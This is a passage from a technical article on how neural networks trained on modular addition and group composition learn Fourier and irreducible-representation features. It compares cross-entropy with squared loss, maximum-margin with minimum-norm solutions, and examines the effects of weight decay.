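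The same formula shows how a small advantage becomes a nearly pure wave. If two aligned frequencies start at 0.012 and 0.010, the second is only at 0.057 when the first reaches 1, so a 20% lead has grown to a factor of 18. If the growth rate were proportional to r instead of r², as it is for a product of two weights, the lead would still be 20%. The r² rate comes from a product of three weights, which the margin proof also relied on.

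In this setting, the winning frequency changes the output and ends the early phase before the losing frequencies can grow, but they don't shrink. Weight decay can remove them. It also changes the growth equation to dr/dt = C r² − λr, so an aligned wave grows only if its starting size is above λ/C. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* describes weight decay as this kind of threshold. In its experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew had most of their power at one frequency. Training failed at the strongest weight decay tested.

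### What the mechanism depends on

The analysis so far assumes small outputs, the complete table, quadratic neurons and, in its strongest proofs, separate training of each neuron's direction and scale.

Small outputs simplify the algebra and also give one frequency time to dominate each neuron. In the example with two frequencies, starting values of 0.0012 and 0.0010 would leave the dominant frequency 168 times larger than the other, compared with only 2.7 times for starting values of 0.12 and 0.10. A neuron that starts too large still holds a mixture of frequencies when the first-order equations stop applying. With very large starting weights, the hidden weights hardly move, and this mechanism has no time to act.

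The phases can also align only if the neuron's output grows. In the equations of He and colleagues, the product α²β sin D stays constant and α²β sets the size of the output, so cutting sin D to a tenth requires the output to grow tenfold. Their error bound puts every softmax probability within 3.3% of 1/p for 512 neurons with no weight larger than 0.02. The bound loosens to 39% after every neuron's output grows tenfold. Both figures assume the worst case, in which all the neurons shift the same logit in the same direction. Random phases make the actual deviations smaller, so the phases in such a network can largely align while the probabilities are still nearly uniform.

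When pairs are missing from the table, the frequencies no longer cancel exactly, as also happens in the margin proof, so the frequencies within a neuron begin to affect one another. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* finds that for randomly chosen pairs and random label errors, the first-order gradient keeps its form on average, scaled by the share of correct labels, with a sampling error that averages to zero.

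Replacing the square with a smooth activation such as GELU has milder effects. On the complete table, the linear part of the new activation drops out of the first-order term for the same reason that u_a² and v_b² do. It does contribute to the second-order term, which is p times larger in squared loss than in cross-entropy, so the two losses could diverge sooner with such an activation than with the square.

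ReLU has a corner at zero, so the expansion doesn't apply to it, and the frequencies no longer separate exactly. Phase alignment still occurs, but in the experiments of He and colleagues it took about 8,000 steps with ReLU, compared with 5,000 with the square. The network relies on the part of the activation that is the same for x and −x. When they replaced the ReLU in a trained network with x or x³, neither of which has such a part, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for p = 23.

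The strongest convergence proof also changes the training procedure. In their group-composition paper, He and colleagues hold each neuron's scale at a small fixed value while its three weight vectors move on unit spheres. They then freeze those directions and train the scales. Fixing the scale keeps the outputs small while one frequency comes to dominate each neuron. The paper bounds the distance between true training and first-order training, and a small enough scale makes that distance as small as desired over any fixed amount of progress. Because the total power is fixed, the other frequencies shrink as the dominant one grows, and in the limit they vanish.

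In the first-order equations for ordinary gradient descent, the speed at which a neuron's direction turns and the percentage rate at which its norm grows are both proportional to its norm. A neuron that starts slightly larger or better aligned than the others therefore gains on them in both norm and alignment. This acceleration gives each neuron a single frequency, but it also exaggerates differences between neurons.

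He and colleagues report this problem in quadratic networks. Training was often unstable because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grew quickly and dominated the output before the rest had developed. Normalizing the gradient reduced the imbalance. ReLU networks developed the expected features more reliably, even though the exact theory describes them less well. A ReLU neuron has order 2, so a small neuron's percentage growth rate doesn't increase with its size, and an early lead in size matters less.

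## When minimum-norm fitting and maximum margin give the same network

The shared gradient describes only the start of training. As weight decay vanishes, the global minimum of cross-entropy approaches a maximum-margin solution, while that of squared loss approaches a minimum-norm exact fit. On the complete table, both criteria give the same networks if the targets are centered and the weights are measured by the L2,3 norm.

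### The derivation

The two problems are:

- maximum margin: minimize the L2,3 norm subject to every margin being at least 1;
- minimum-norm fit: minimize the L2,3 norm subject to the logits matching the centered target on every pair.

The centered target is 1 − 1/p at the right answer and −1/p elsewhere, so a network that fits it exactly has a margin of 1 on every pair and satisfies the constraints of the margin problem. The sum of its cubed neuron norms is therefore at least 1/γ*, the lowest value possible with a margin of 1.

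Now take any maximum-margin network and scale its weights until the margin is 1.

1. *All its wrong logits are equal.* This is part of the margin proof.
2. *Its logits sum to zero.* Each neuron's output vector w does, so the total does too.
3. *It fits the centered target.* If every wrong logit is F, the right logit is F + 1, and the sum pF + 1 is zero. This gives F = −1/p.

The network is therefore an exact fit, and no exact fit has a smaller norm. Conversely, any minimum-norm fit has the same norm and a margin of 1, so it also solves the margin problem, and the two problems have the same solutions.

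For p = 5, with d = a + b − c, the centered target is

(2/5) (cos(2πd/5) + cos(4πd/5)).

The target equals 0.8 at d = 0 and −0.2 at every other d. The network with eight neurons per frequency outputs the sum of the two cosines, so multiplying all its weights by the cube root of 2/5, about 0.737, makes it output the target. The margin then falls from 2.5 to 1, and the sum of cubed neuron norms falls from 82.2 to 32.9, which equals 1/γ*.

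All the ingredients are in the proof by Morwani and colleagues, but no paper on modular addition seems to state the equivalence itself.

The closest precedent concerns linear classifiers. Wang, Muthukumar and Thrampoulidis (2021) give a condition under which the maximum-margin classifier fits centered labels exactly (*Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification*). Cross-entropy and squared loss then lead to the same classification error. They note that with more than two classes, exact fitting doesn't follow directly from the usual support-vector argument. An example can be a support vector because of one wrong answer while the logits for the other wrong answers are much lower.

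Their condition holds with high probability for certain kinds of random data when the dimension is high enough. It also holds under neural collapse, in which all examples of a class end up with nearly the same hidden activations. Neither applies to the addition table. The calculation by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan implies that pairs with the same sum have different activations even in a maximum-margin network. The wrong logits are equal here because the table is symmetric.

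The matching targets also depend on the loss. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) pairs cross-entropy with the centered encoding, but pairs a multiclass boosting loss with targets of +1 and −1.

### Ordinary one-hot targets

One-hot targets add 1/p to every entry of the centered target. The margin is still 1, but the logits of a maximum-margin network sum to zero, so it cannot fit these targets. The minimum-norm fit must have a slightly larger norm than the maximum-margin network with margin 1.

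An extra neuron with three constant weight vectors can supply the constant. It adds about 1.3√p to the sum of cubed norms, which raises the sum from 32.9 to 35.8 when p = 5.

It is cheaper to add a small constant to the output weights of the existing Fourier neurons. The factor (u_a + v_b)² is positive on average, so an offset of 1/(2(p−1)) times the wave's amplitude is enough to produce 1/p. The offset also multiplies the waves in (u_a + v_b)², but their contributions cancel across neurons, because their leftover phases are among those that already cancel in the centered fit. If the wave amplitudes are also slightly rebalanced, the sum of cubed norms increases only by the factor

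√(1 + 1/(2(p−1)²)).

The increase is 1.6% for p = 5 and 0.005% for p = 71. The minimum-norm fit has a norm no larger than this network's, so for p = 5 its normalized margin is more than 98% of γ*. An output bias without weight decay would supply the constant without adding to the norm, making the equivalence exact again.

Training may not find the lower-norm solution, because a network that starts from small weights should grow a constant neuron first. Even then, the effect on the normalized margin is small, about 8% for p = 5 and 0.5% for p = 71.

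### Any strength of weight decay

The same symmetry gives a stronger result: with an L2,3 penalty and centered targets, weight decay does not have to vanish. Let κ be the class-weighted margin averaged over all pairs. For any network,

- the sum of cubed neuron norms is at least κ/γ*;
- the mean cross-entropy is at least log(1 + (p−1) exp(−κ));
- half the mean squared loss is at least ½(1 − 1/p)(1 − κ)².

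The norm bound comes from the margin proof. The cross-entropy bound holds because the loss is convex, so for a given average gap between right and wrong logits, unequal gaps give a higher loss than equal ones. The squared-loss bound holds because, among all outputs with the same κ, a multiple of the centered target has the smallest squared length.

A maximum-margin network with correctly scaled weights reaches all three bounds at once, and no other network does. The global minimum of either loss is therefore a maximum-margin network, unless the penalty is strong enough to shrink all the weights to zero. Changing the loss or the penalty strength changes only the scale of the weights.

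Soudry and colleagues warned that a fixed penalty generally does not give the maximum margin, but this table is an exception. The result also helps explain why the quadratic networks of Morwani and colleagues came close to γ* with a fixed penalty. It concerns only global minima, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach one.

### Other norms and incomplete tables

The derivation does not work for the Euclidean norm, which ordinary weight decay penalizes. An exact fit still needs every frequency at equal strength, but a network may be able to reach a wide margin without this.

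For p = 23, each frequency can be built from six neurons of equal norm, with phases that cancel all the unwanted waves. A network built this way with all 11 frequencies has 6.95 times the margin of one with only frequencies 1, 5 and 7, but its cubed Euclidean norm is 7.02 times as large. The three-frequency network therefore has the slightly larger normalized margin. Its wrong logits are unequal, so no rescaling can make it an exact fit. The comparison shows that making the wrong logits equal can reduce the normalized margin under the Euclidean norm. It does not identify the optimum under that norm, because other networks may have a larger normalized margin than either of these.

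Removing pairs from the table breaks its symmetry, so the maximum-margin network may give some pairs margins above 1 or make some wrong logits lower than others. Fitting with squared loss would move those logits back to their targets but increase the norm. The two solutions can still coincide, but only if the maximum-margin network matches the target on every training pair.

With few enough pairs, neither problem selects the Fourier network for the full table. A network that memorizes n pairs, with two neurons for each, has a smaller L2,3 norm than the full-table solution whenever

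n < p √(2(p−1)).

For p = 97 this is 1,344 pairs, or about 14% of the table. Above that number, this simple memorizing network has a larger norm than the Fourier solution, but another network could still have a smaller one. Gromov's networks trained on 49% of the table for p = 97, well above the threshold.

### Exact fits of different sizes

Squared loss alone does not select the smallest fit, because every exact fit has a loss of zero. The memorizing network of Morwani and colleagues is one such fit. For each pair (a, b), its two neurons have these weights:

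- u is 1 at a, v is 1 at b, and w is 1/4 at a + b;
- u is 1 at a, v is −1 at b, and w is −1/4 at a + b.

All other entries are zero. When the input is (a, b), the squared sums are 4 and 0, so the two neurons add 1 to the logit of the correct answer. If only one of the two numbers matches, both squared sums are 1 and the outputs cancel. If neither matches, both squared sums are 0. Together, the 2p² neurons reproduce the one-hot targets exactly.

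The construction works for any table of answers, including a random one, so it does not use the addition rule. Subtracting the mean from each w makes it fit the centered target exactly. The resulting network also has equal wrong logits and the same margin on every pair, so these two properties do not guarantee a maximum margin.

Every network below has a margin of 1 for p = 5. The amplitudes within each neuron are rescaled to minimize that neuron's norm.

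| Network for p = 5 | Right logit, wrong logits | Sum of cubed neuron norms | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neurons | 0.8, −0.2 | 32.9 | 0.0304 |
| Fourier neurons with offset outputs | 1, 0 | 33.4 | 0.0300 |
| Fourier neurons and a constant neuron | 1, 0 | 35.8 | 0.0280 |
| Memorizing neurons, centered outputs | 0.8, −0.2 | 58.1 | 0.0172 |
| Memorizing neurons | 1, 0 | 65.0 | 0.0154 |

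The advantage of the Fourier network grows with p. With centered outputs, the memorizing network's sum is p/√(2(p−1)) times as large.

According to Morwani and colleagues, training doesn't reach solutions with memorizing neurons because those solutions have lower margins. Under squared loss, something else has to favor small weights or prevent the memorizing neurons from forming.

### Whether training reaches the smallest fit

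Weight decay directly pushes the weights towards smaller values. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove that gradient flow with a small decay λ has two phases. The weights first follow the path they would take without decay, until they reach a connected set of points where the gradient of the loss is zero. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift along this set in the direction that reduces their Euclidean norm.

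This result describes how a network trained with squared loss could fit the data first and reduce its weight norm later. The proof assumes that training without weight decay converges. With cross-entropy, that assumption fails once the weights start growing without limit. The drift follows the local slope of the norm, so it can stop at a local minimum.

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) analyze both classification and regression in smooth homogeneous networks trained with large initial weights, zero initial output and small weight decay. At first, the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. It later moves to a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem for classification, or of the minimum-norm problem for regression.

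The quadratic network is smooth and homogeneous, so it fits this framework. But these results also concern the Euclidean norm, and the detailed classification analysis covers only two classes. Lyu and colleagues therefore connect squared loss to minimum-norm fitting and cross-entropy to maximum margin, but they do not show that the two problems have the same solution here.

Without weight decay, the early dynamics might still lead to the minimum-norm fit. The margin proof implies that an exact fit of the centered target has the minimum L2,3 norm if and only if every nonzero neuron has the form that the margin theorem requires. Tian's exact networks with six neurons per frequency meet this condition, so 3(p−1) neurons are enough to reach γ*, fewer than the 4(p−1) in the theorem.

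The first-order equations push neurons towards this form. Besides selecting a frequency and aligning its phases, they add power to û, v̂ and ŵ at the same rate, so a neuron that starts small ends up with nearly equal amplitudes. One part of this balance also survives after the outputs become large. Under any loss, gradient flow without decay keeps

‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖w‖²

constant for each neuron, and this quantity is zero for a neuron of the required form. If the neurons keep their form while training adjusts their sizes and phases to fit the targets, the network reaches the minimum norm without any pressure to reduce it. No theorem guarantees that they will. Gromov's unregularized networks had periodic weights and nearly matching phases, which points in this direction but does not establish an exact optimum.

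### Measured margins under both losses

The most direct evidence comes from *Grokking modular arithmetic can be explained by margin maximization*, a 2023 workshop paper by Mohamadi, Li and colleagues. They found that gradient descent without regularization tended to maximize the normalized margin of quadratic networks on problems modulo p, with squared loss as well as with cross-entropy.

The normalized margin can rise for different reasons under the two losses. With cross-entropy, the raw margin can keep growing. With squared loss, the normalized margin can rise while the network is still learning to fit its targets. Once the outputs reach those targets, the raw margin is fixed, so the normalized margin can rise further only if the weights shrink.

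The workshop paper also divides the margin by the cube of a different norm, the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any weight. Cosines are not the best neurons under this norm. After the squares cancel, a neuron's average class-weighted margin is linear in each of its weights, so if every weight must lie between −1 and 1, some best neuron has all its weights at those limits. A square wave's average margin is about twice that of a cosine with the same peak. In a wide enough network, the largest ℓ∞ margin requires neurons with an average margin at least as high as the square wave's, so the maximum-margin network does not consist of pure cosine waves. The paper's finding supports a general tendency towards wide margins under both losses, but the paper does not test whether squared loss reaches the L2,3 optimum.

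Later work by the same group complicates the unregularized result. In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamadi, Li and colleagues trained quadratic networks with squared loss to output p for a correct sum and 0 for an incorrect one. With a small ℓ∞ penalty, the largest weight stayed roughly constant as p increased, which agrees with their proof that suitable exact fits exist with no weight larger than 1. Without the penalty, a few weights grew with p. They considered this unimportant to the overall behavior, but the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest weight, so even a few such weights lower the normalized margin.

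They also report that gradient descent did not seem to find the solution Gromov had written down. The choice of norm might be part of the reason, since an ℓ∞ penalty does not favor pure cosines.

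## How the trained solutions differ: frequencies used, false peaks and output size

The two losses have the same optimal networks when training uses the complete table, centered targets and an L2,3 penalty. Most experiments do not meet all of these conditions, usually because they use ordinary weight decay. The trained networks can then differ in how many frequencies they use, how they score wrong answers and how large their logits are.

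### How many frequencies each loss needs

The centered target contains every nonzero frequency at the same strength, so an exact fit needs all (p−1)/2 of them. Suppose that a network gives answer c the score Σ A_k cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), where A_k is the amplitude of frequency k. Its squared error on each pair is then

(p/2) × Σ_k (A_k − 2/p)².

Each missing frequency leaves 2/(p−1) of the starting centered squared error. Correct classification needs only a positive margin. For p = 5, a network using only frequency 1 gets every sum right but leaves half of that error.

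The best-known frequency count comes from the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. They trained it with cross-entropy on 30% of the table for p = 113, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. It relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks trained from other random starting weights used three or four frequencies each, and the sets differed. When Nanda and colleagues deleted all the other frequencies from the main network's logits, its loss fell by 70%. By contrast, an exact squared-loss fit would still get every sum right after that deletion, but 91% of the centered error would return.

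Cross-entropy does not always lead to so few frequencies. The ReLU networks of He and colleagues used all 11 frequencies for p = 23. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained two-layer ReLU networks with 256 neurons for p = 97. The loss, optimizer, weight decay and share of the table used for training matched those of Nanda and colleagues, but the neurons' strongest frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all 48. The architecture must therefore affect the number of frequencies, possibly through the weight decay penalty on each one.

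### The cost of a frequency under weight decay

Plain weight decay penalizes the squared norm of the weights. A quadratic network's output scales with the cube of its weights, so the penalty for a wave of amplitude A is roughly proportional to A^(2/3). Doubling a wave's amplitude raises its penalty by 59%, while adding a second wave of the same amplitude raises the total by 100%. Weight decay therefore favors a few strong waves over many weak ones.

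With too few waves, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so the amplitudes must grow to keep the margin. The table compares four sets of frequencies for p = 113, with equal amplitudes within each set. Nanda and colleagues found the sets in the second and third rows in trained transformers. The gap is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, divided by the sum of the amplitudes. A single wave of amplitude 1 has a cost of 1.

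| Frequencies | Smallest gap | Cost at margin 1, if a wave costs A^(2/3) | Cost at margin 1, if a wave costs A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 75 | 647 |
| 40, 44, 53 | 0.18 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 0.48 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| All 56 | 1.01 | 3.8 | 0.99 |

With the A^(2/3) cost, five frequencies have a lower cost than all 56 if their smallest gap exceeds about 0.30. The smallest gap for the main network's five is well above that. The three sets of four frequencies have costs between 3.0 and 3.5 units, also lower than the full set's. Only the set of three has a higher cost, although unequal amplitudes would lower it.

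This count is heuristic. It assumes that every frequency uses the same arrangement of neurons, it compares margins instead of losses, and it does not show that training finds the set of frequencies with the smallest weight norm. It also describes a quadratic network, not a transformer. A transformer multiplies more trained matrices in sequence, so the weight norm needed to produce a wave should grow even more slowly with the wave's amplitude, which strengthens the preference for a few strong waves.

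The last column applies to two-layer ReLU networks. These have order 2, so their squared norm grows in proportion to the logits, and a wave of amplitude A adds about A to it. Concentrating the amplitude in a few frequencies therefore doesn't reduce the squared norm, and the full set requires less than half the squared norm that the five frequencies do. This is consistent with the networks of Swaroop and of He and colleagues, which use the full range of frequencies. The column also applies to quadratic networks with an L2,3 penalty, for which Morwani and colleagues proved that every frequency appears.

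Two further results support the same conclusion. In their modular-addition paper, He and colleagues compared hand-built networks with the same number of neurons but different sets of frequencies and phases. The networks with every frequency and evenly spread phases had the largest gap between right and wrong answers. In some of their transformers, Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The embedding and unembedding matrices of these networks were not concentrated on a few frequencies. The loss was the same, so the regularizer seems to affect how many frequencies a network uses.

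Weight decay should act differently under squared loss than under cross-entropy. The squared error has a separate term for each frequency, which depends only on that frequency's amplitude. If the weight penalty is also a sum of separate terms for each frequency, strengthening one frequency never makes another less useful. Every frequency then offers the same benefit for the same penalty, so the solution with the lowest total loss keeps all of them or, under very strong decay, none. Under cross-entropy, once five frequencies have made the wrong answers very unlikely, a sixth lowers the loss only slightly.

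Under squared loss, training could still miss a frequency if all its waves start below the growth threshold that weight decay sets. Tian's networks, trained with weak weight decay, kept every frequency.

### One circle or maximally separated classes

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes networks that use even fewer frequencies. In ReLU networks trained with learned embeddings for p = 97, the output weights for the 97 answers lay on a single circle. This solution has rank two because the weights occupy only two dimensions.

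They compare the circle with a simplex, in which every pair of answers is equally far apart and the separation is as wide as possible. A simplex of p answers needs p−1 dimensions. Placing the answers on a circle takes one Fourier frequency, the fewest possible, while forming a simplex takes all the frequencies at equal strength.

The simplex has the lower cross-entropy, since its wrong answers are further from the right one. Tan and colleagues prove that, for vectors of fixed length, this advantage approaches a constant as p grows. The circle has the smaller norm, which they measure by the sum of the singular values of the output matrix, because ordinary weight decay penalizes this sum when the matrix is a product of two trained matrices. The sum is √(2p) for the circle and √(p(p−1)) for the simplex, so the difference grows in proportion to p.

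For p = 97 and vectors of length one, the simplex's loss is about 0.236 lower than the circle's, but its norm is 96.5, compared with 13.9 for the circle. The circle has the lower total of loss and penalty once the penalty strength exceeds 0.236/82.6, or about 0.003. This threshold shrinks like 1/p.

This comparison depends heavily on fixing the length of the vectors. At length one, the cross-entropy is about 3.81 for the circle and 3.58 for the simplex, compared with 4.57 for guessing, so neither network would count as well trained. Lowering the loss requires longer vectors, and the circle needs much longer ones than the simplex because its neighboring answers are so close together.

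Comparing the codes at an equal margin changes the ranking. For p = 113 and a margin of 1, with the required scaling split equally between the output weights and the hidden features, the norms are about 382 for one circle, 112 for the simplex, and 48 for the five circles of the transformer's key frequencies. Weight decay can therefore favor a few circles over the simplex, but this calculation does not explain why a network would use only one.

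### False peaks at 2a and 2b

The second difference is in the outputs for wrong answers. In their modular-addition paper, He and colleagues have each neuron use the same input vector for both numbers (u = v). Their predictor then has its main peak at the correct answer, a + b, and two smaller, false peaks at 2a and 2b.

The false peaks come from two of the unwanted waves in the phase-cancellation table for squared loss, those with angles 2α − γ and 2β − γ. The phase that remains in each is the difference between the two input phases, φ and ψ. With independent input phases these waves cancel, as before, but with a shared vector the difference is zero in every neuron and they add up. Averaging over evenly spread phases gives, for each neuron,

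- shared input vector: ½ cos(α+β−γ) + ¼ cos(2α−γ) + ¼ cos(2β−γ);
- separate input vectors: ½ cos(α+β−γ).

Summing over all frequencies turns each wave into a spike at one answer. With a shared vector, the false spikes are half as high as the correct one, which matches the predictor that He and colleagues derive in their proof. Separate vectors produce no false spikes.

For p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the right answer is 2 and the false peaks are at 1 and 3. Up to scaling and a constant, the scores for answers 0 to 4 are 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. If a = b, all three peaks fall on the right answer, so the margin is four times as large as when a ≠ b.

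He and colleagues' group-composition paper states the same predictor, with its false peaks, for networks with two separate input vectors and independent phases, but the lemma that proves it assumes a shared vector. For separate vectors, the average above gives a predictor without false peaks. The false peaks therefore result from sharing the vector and are not a general feature of wide networks.

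Cross-entropy can approach zero even with the false peaks, because the right answer has the highest score on every pair and scaling up the logits is enough. At large margins, though, the false peaks account for most of the remaining loss, because they are the highest-scoring wrong answers. Long training could therefore shrink them if the network has some way to do so.

Squared loss penalizes false peaks at any scale. For any p, the best multiple of this predictor leaves exactly one third of the centered squared error on the complete table. For large p, the right answer's logit is then about 2/3 when a and b differ, and the logits at the false peaks are about 1/3.

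Changing the phases cannot remove the false peaks. In a Fourier feature with a shared input vector, the correct wave and the two false ones depend on the phases in the same way, so their relative sizes never change. The network needs another kind of neuron, which could be one whose input weights are a constant plus a wave of frequency 2k and whose output weights are a wave of frequency k. Squaring the inputs produces waves in 2a and 2b, which can cancel the false peaks if the output has the opposite sign.

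A network with shared input vectors and enough neurons can therefore fit the targets exactly, but only if some neurons are mixed rather than pure Fourier features. Under squared loss, such a network should either develop mixed neurons or stop with a third of the error remaining. This prediction follows from the algebra and appears to be untested.

### The size of the logits

Without weight decay, cross-entropy keeps increasing the logits as long as rounding errors don't interfere. He et al. isolate this growth in the second stage of their training on group composition, when only the neurons' scales change.

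For a wide enough network that already gets every product right, they prove that a scale shared by all the neurons grows at least logarithmically with training time. For a group of n elements, the loss falls below any small value ε in time of order n/ε. In their experiments, scales that could vary between neurons also grew logarithmically. With logarithmic growth of this kind, each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the margin.

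Under squared loss, by contrast, the same setup with fixed directions gives a loss that is quadratic in the shared scale, because the logits are proportional to that scale. Gradient flow converges exponentially fast to the scale that minimizes the loss. If the directions allow an exact fit, the final margin equals the gap between the two target values, which is 1 for both one-hot and centered targets.

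The difference can be large in trained networks. The main transformer of Nanda and colleagues reached a cross-entropy of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on held-out pairs, even with weight decay. If all 112 wrong answers had the same logit, this loss would correspond to a lead of about 20 for the correct answer. The same calculation gives a lead of about 21 for the ReLU network of He and colleagues with p = 23.

An exact squared-loss fit for p = 113 has a lead of 1 and a cross-entropy of 3.74, compared with 4.73 for guessing. Judged by cross-entropy, the network looks barely trained, although it gets every sum right.

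Targets for squared loss can have any scale, so a large lead does not prove that a network was trained with cross-entropy. For example, a network that exactly fits the targets of Mohamadi and colleagues has a lead of p.

### Identifying the loss from a trained network

These differences suggest how one could use a network's weights and logits to infer which loss it was trained with. The first measurement compares the shape of the logits with the shape of the centered target, ignoring overall size. After subtracting the mean logit for each training pair, one finds the single multiple of the centered target that best fits the results across all pairs. The share of the variation that this fit leaves unexplained depends on the solution.

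| Solution on the complete table | Unexplained share |
|---|---|
| Exact squared-loss fit | 0 |
| Maximum-margin network under the L2,3 norm | 0 |
| All frequencies, with false peaks at half height | 33% |
| One frequency, p = 5 | 50% |
| Five equal frequencies, p = 113 | 91% |

A large unexplained share rules out an exact squared-loss fit, but the network could still have been trained with squared loss if training stopped early or the network was too small to fit the targets. A share near zero is compatible with either loss, as the first two rows show.

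In that case, the size of the logits is more informative. Under squared loss, the multiple should equal the gap between the target values, or fall slightly below it if weight decay shrinks the weights. Under cross-entropy, it has no fixed value and is often much larger. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training also help, because without weight decay the multiple should settle under squared loss and keep rising under cross-entropy.

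With plain gradient descent, the output weights provide a more exact test. Cross-entropy raises the right logit and lowers the wrong ones by amounts that cancel, so each update to a neuron's p output weights sums to zero. Without weight decay, the sum of those weights therefore never changes. Squared loss with one-hot targets has to raise the mean logit to 1/p, which generally changes that sum. The test requires a copy of the starting weights and does not work with centered targets, which have a mean of zero, or with Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately.

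The shape of the waves does not reliably show which loss a network was trained with. In Swaroop's ReLU networks, the input weights were close to square waves. To test whether the shape mattered, Swaroop built networks by hand with cosine output weights and either square-wave or cosine input weights. With 256 ReLU neurons, square waves were slightly more accurate than cosines (98.5% against 97.9%). With 64 quadratic neurons, cosines were clearly more accurate (95.6% against 80.2%). The best shape therefore depends on the activation function, even without training.

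One could compare the two losses directly by training the same quadratic network twice on the complete table for p = 113, with the same starting weights and ordinary weight decay, changing only the loss. If the cost argument is right and training gets close to the lowest-cost solution, the squared-loss network should keep all 56 frequencies and the cross-entropy network only a few. If both networks kept all 56, the small number of frequencies in transformers would need an explanation specific to their architecture.

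## Irreducible representations in non-commutative groups

In modular addition, all the nontrivial irreducible representations (irreps) have the same size, and on the complete table both losses have the same best networks under the L2,3 norm. In a non-commutative group, where the order of the two elements matters, the irreps come in different sizes, and the margin theorem then needs an extra condition. For groups that don't meet this condition, the best network under cross-entropy leaves out irreps that a network needs to minimize squared loss.

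### The six permutations of three objects

The smallest non-commutative group is S3, which consists of the six ways to rearrange three objects or, equivalently, the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle. Besides the identity, there are two rotations, called three-cycles because they move all three corners, and three reflections, called transpositions because they swap two corners. Rotating and then reflecting the triangle gives a different result from reflecting and then rotating it. Numbers give the same product in either order, so an irrep that assigns a single number to each element cannot distinguish the two results, and at least one irrep must use larger matrices.

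S3 has three irreps. The trivial one assigns 1 to every element. The sign irrep assigns 1 to the identity and the rotations, and −1 to the reflections. The standard irrep assigns to each element the 2 × 2 matrix that moves the triangle in the plane. An element's character, written χ, is the trace of its matrix. Elements of the same conjugacy class have equal characters, and the classes of S3 are the identity, the rotations, and the reflections.

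| Irrep | Dimension d | χ at the identity | χ at the 3 transpositions | χ at the 2 three-cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

A weight vector has one entry for each group element. The group's Fourier transform turns it into one d × d matrix of coefficients for each irrep of dimension d. For S3 these matrices hold 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 numbers, as many as the weight vector has entries. The counterpart of a Fourier feature is a neuron whose u, v and w all come from a single irrep.

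An irrep gives answer c the score χ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. The sign irrep gives this largest score to three of the six answers, so on its own it can only narrow the choice to half the group. Adding twice the standard irrep's score to the sign's gives 5 for the right answer and −1 for every wrong one. Divided by 6, these are the entries of the centered target. For any group G with |G| elements, the centered target is

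Σ (d/|G|) χ(abc⁻¹), summed over the nontrivial irreps.

Every nontrivial irrep appears in this sum, so a network that fits the target exactly must produce all of them.

### The margin theorem for groups

Morwani and colleagues extend their theorem to the complete table of any finite group whose irreps can all be written with real matrices. The network is again quadratic, with at least 2 Σ d³ neurons, and all sums in the theorem run over the nontrivial irreps. The condition is that

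Σ d^1.5 χ(C) < 0

for every conjugacy class C other than the identity. The maximum normalized L2,3 margin is then

γ* = 2 / (3 √(3|G|) Σ d^2.5).

In any network that reaches it, every nonzero neuron uses a single nontrivial irrep, and every nontrivial irrep occurs in at least one neuron.

For S3, the sum in the condition is −1 at the transpositions and 1 − 2^1.5, or about −1.83, at the three-cycles. Therefore the condition holds, and γ* is 0.0236 for networks with at least 18 neurons.

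The condition comes from how the proof handles wrong answers. For modular addition, the proof could replace the largest wrong logit with a plain average of the wrong logits. For non-commutative groups, that average would give the best neuron for an irrep of dimension d a margin proportional to 1/√d. One-dimensional irreps would then always have the largest margin, so for S3 every neuron would use the sign representation, and the network could not solve the task.

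Morwani and colleagues instead use a weighted average, with weights that make the best neurons of all the nontrivial irreps equally good. For S3, each wrong answer that differs from the right one by a transposition gets a weight of 0.15, and each one that differs by a three-cycle gets 0.27. The three-cycles get more weight because sign neurons cannot distinguish them from the right answer. In general, the weight on a wrong answer is proportional to −Σ d^1.5 χ(C), where C is the class of abc⁻¹. The condition ensures that no weight is negative, because a weighted average with negative weights can exceed the largest wrong logit.

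The proof also determines how a maximum-margin network divides its norm among the irreps. Each irrep's share of the sum of the neurons' cubed norms is proportional to d^2.5, where d is the irrep's dimension. In S3, the standard irrep (d = 2) gets 85% and the sign irrep (d = 1) gets 15%.

The largest experiment used S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects, whose nontrivial irreps have dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The condition holds for S5, but only narrowly for permutations that move all five objects in one cycle, where the sum is −0.30. Morwani and colleagues trained 2,000 quadratic neurons for 75,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent on cross-entropy, with an L2,3 penalty of 0.00001. The normalized margin approached γ*. Each neuron's power was initially spread over several irreps but ended up in one, and larger irreps had more neurons. Runs on S3 and S4 gave similar results.

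### A group on which the losses should differ

The proof doesn't need the condition on characters for exact fits. In an exact fit, the logits for the wrong answers are all equal, so every weighted average of them is the same, even if some weights are negative. The proof's bound on the norm therefore applies to exact fits in any group with real irreps. The exact fit with the smallest norm always has a normalized margin equal to the formula for γ*, even if a larger margin is possible.

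This gives a sign test like the one for linear models. The minimum-norm exact fit maximizes the margin if and only if no weight on a wrong answer is negative. If one is negative, a wide enough network can reach a larger margin by leaving out at least one irrep. No paper seems to state this test, but it follows from the proof by Morwani and colleagues and standard linear-programming duality.

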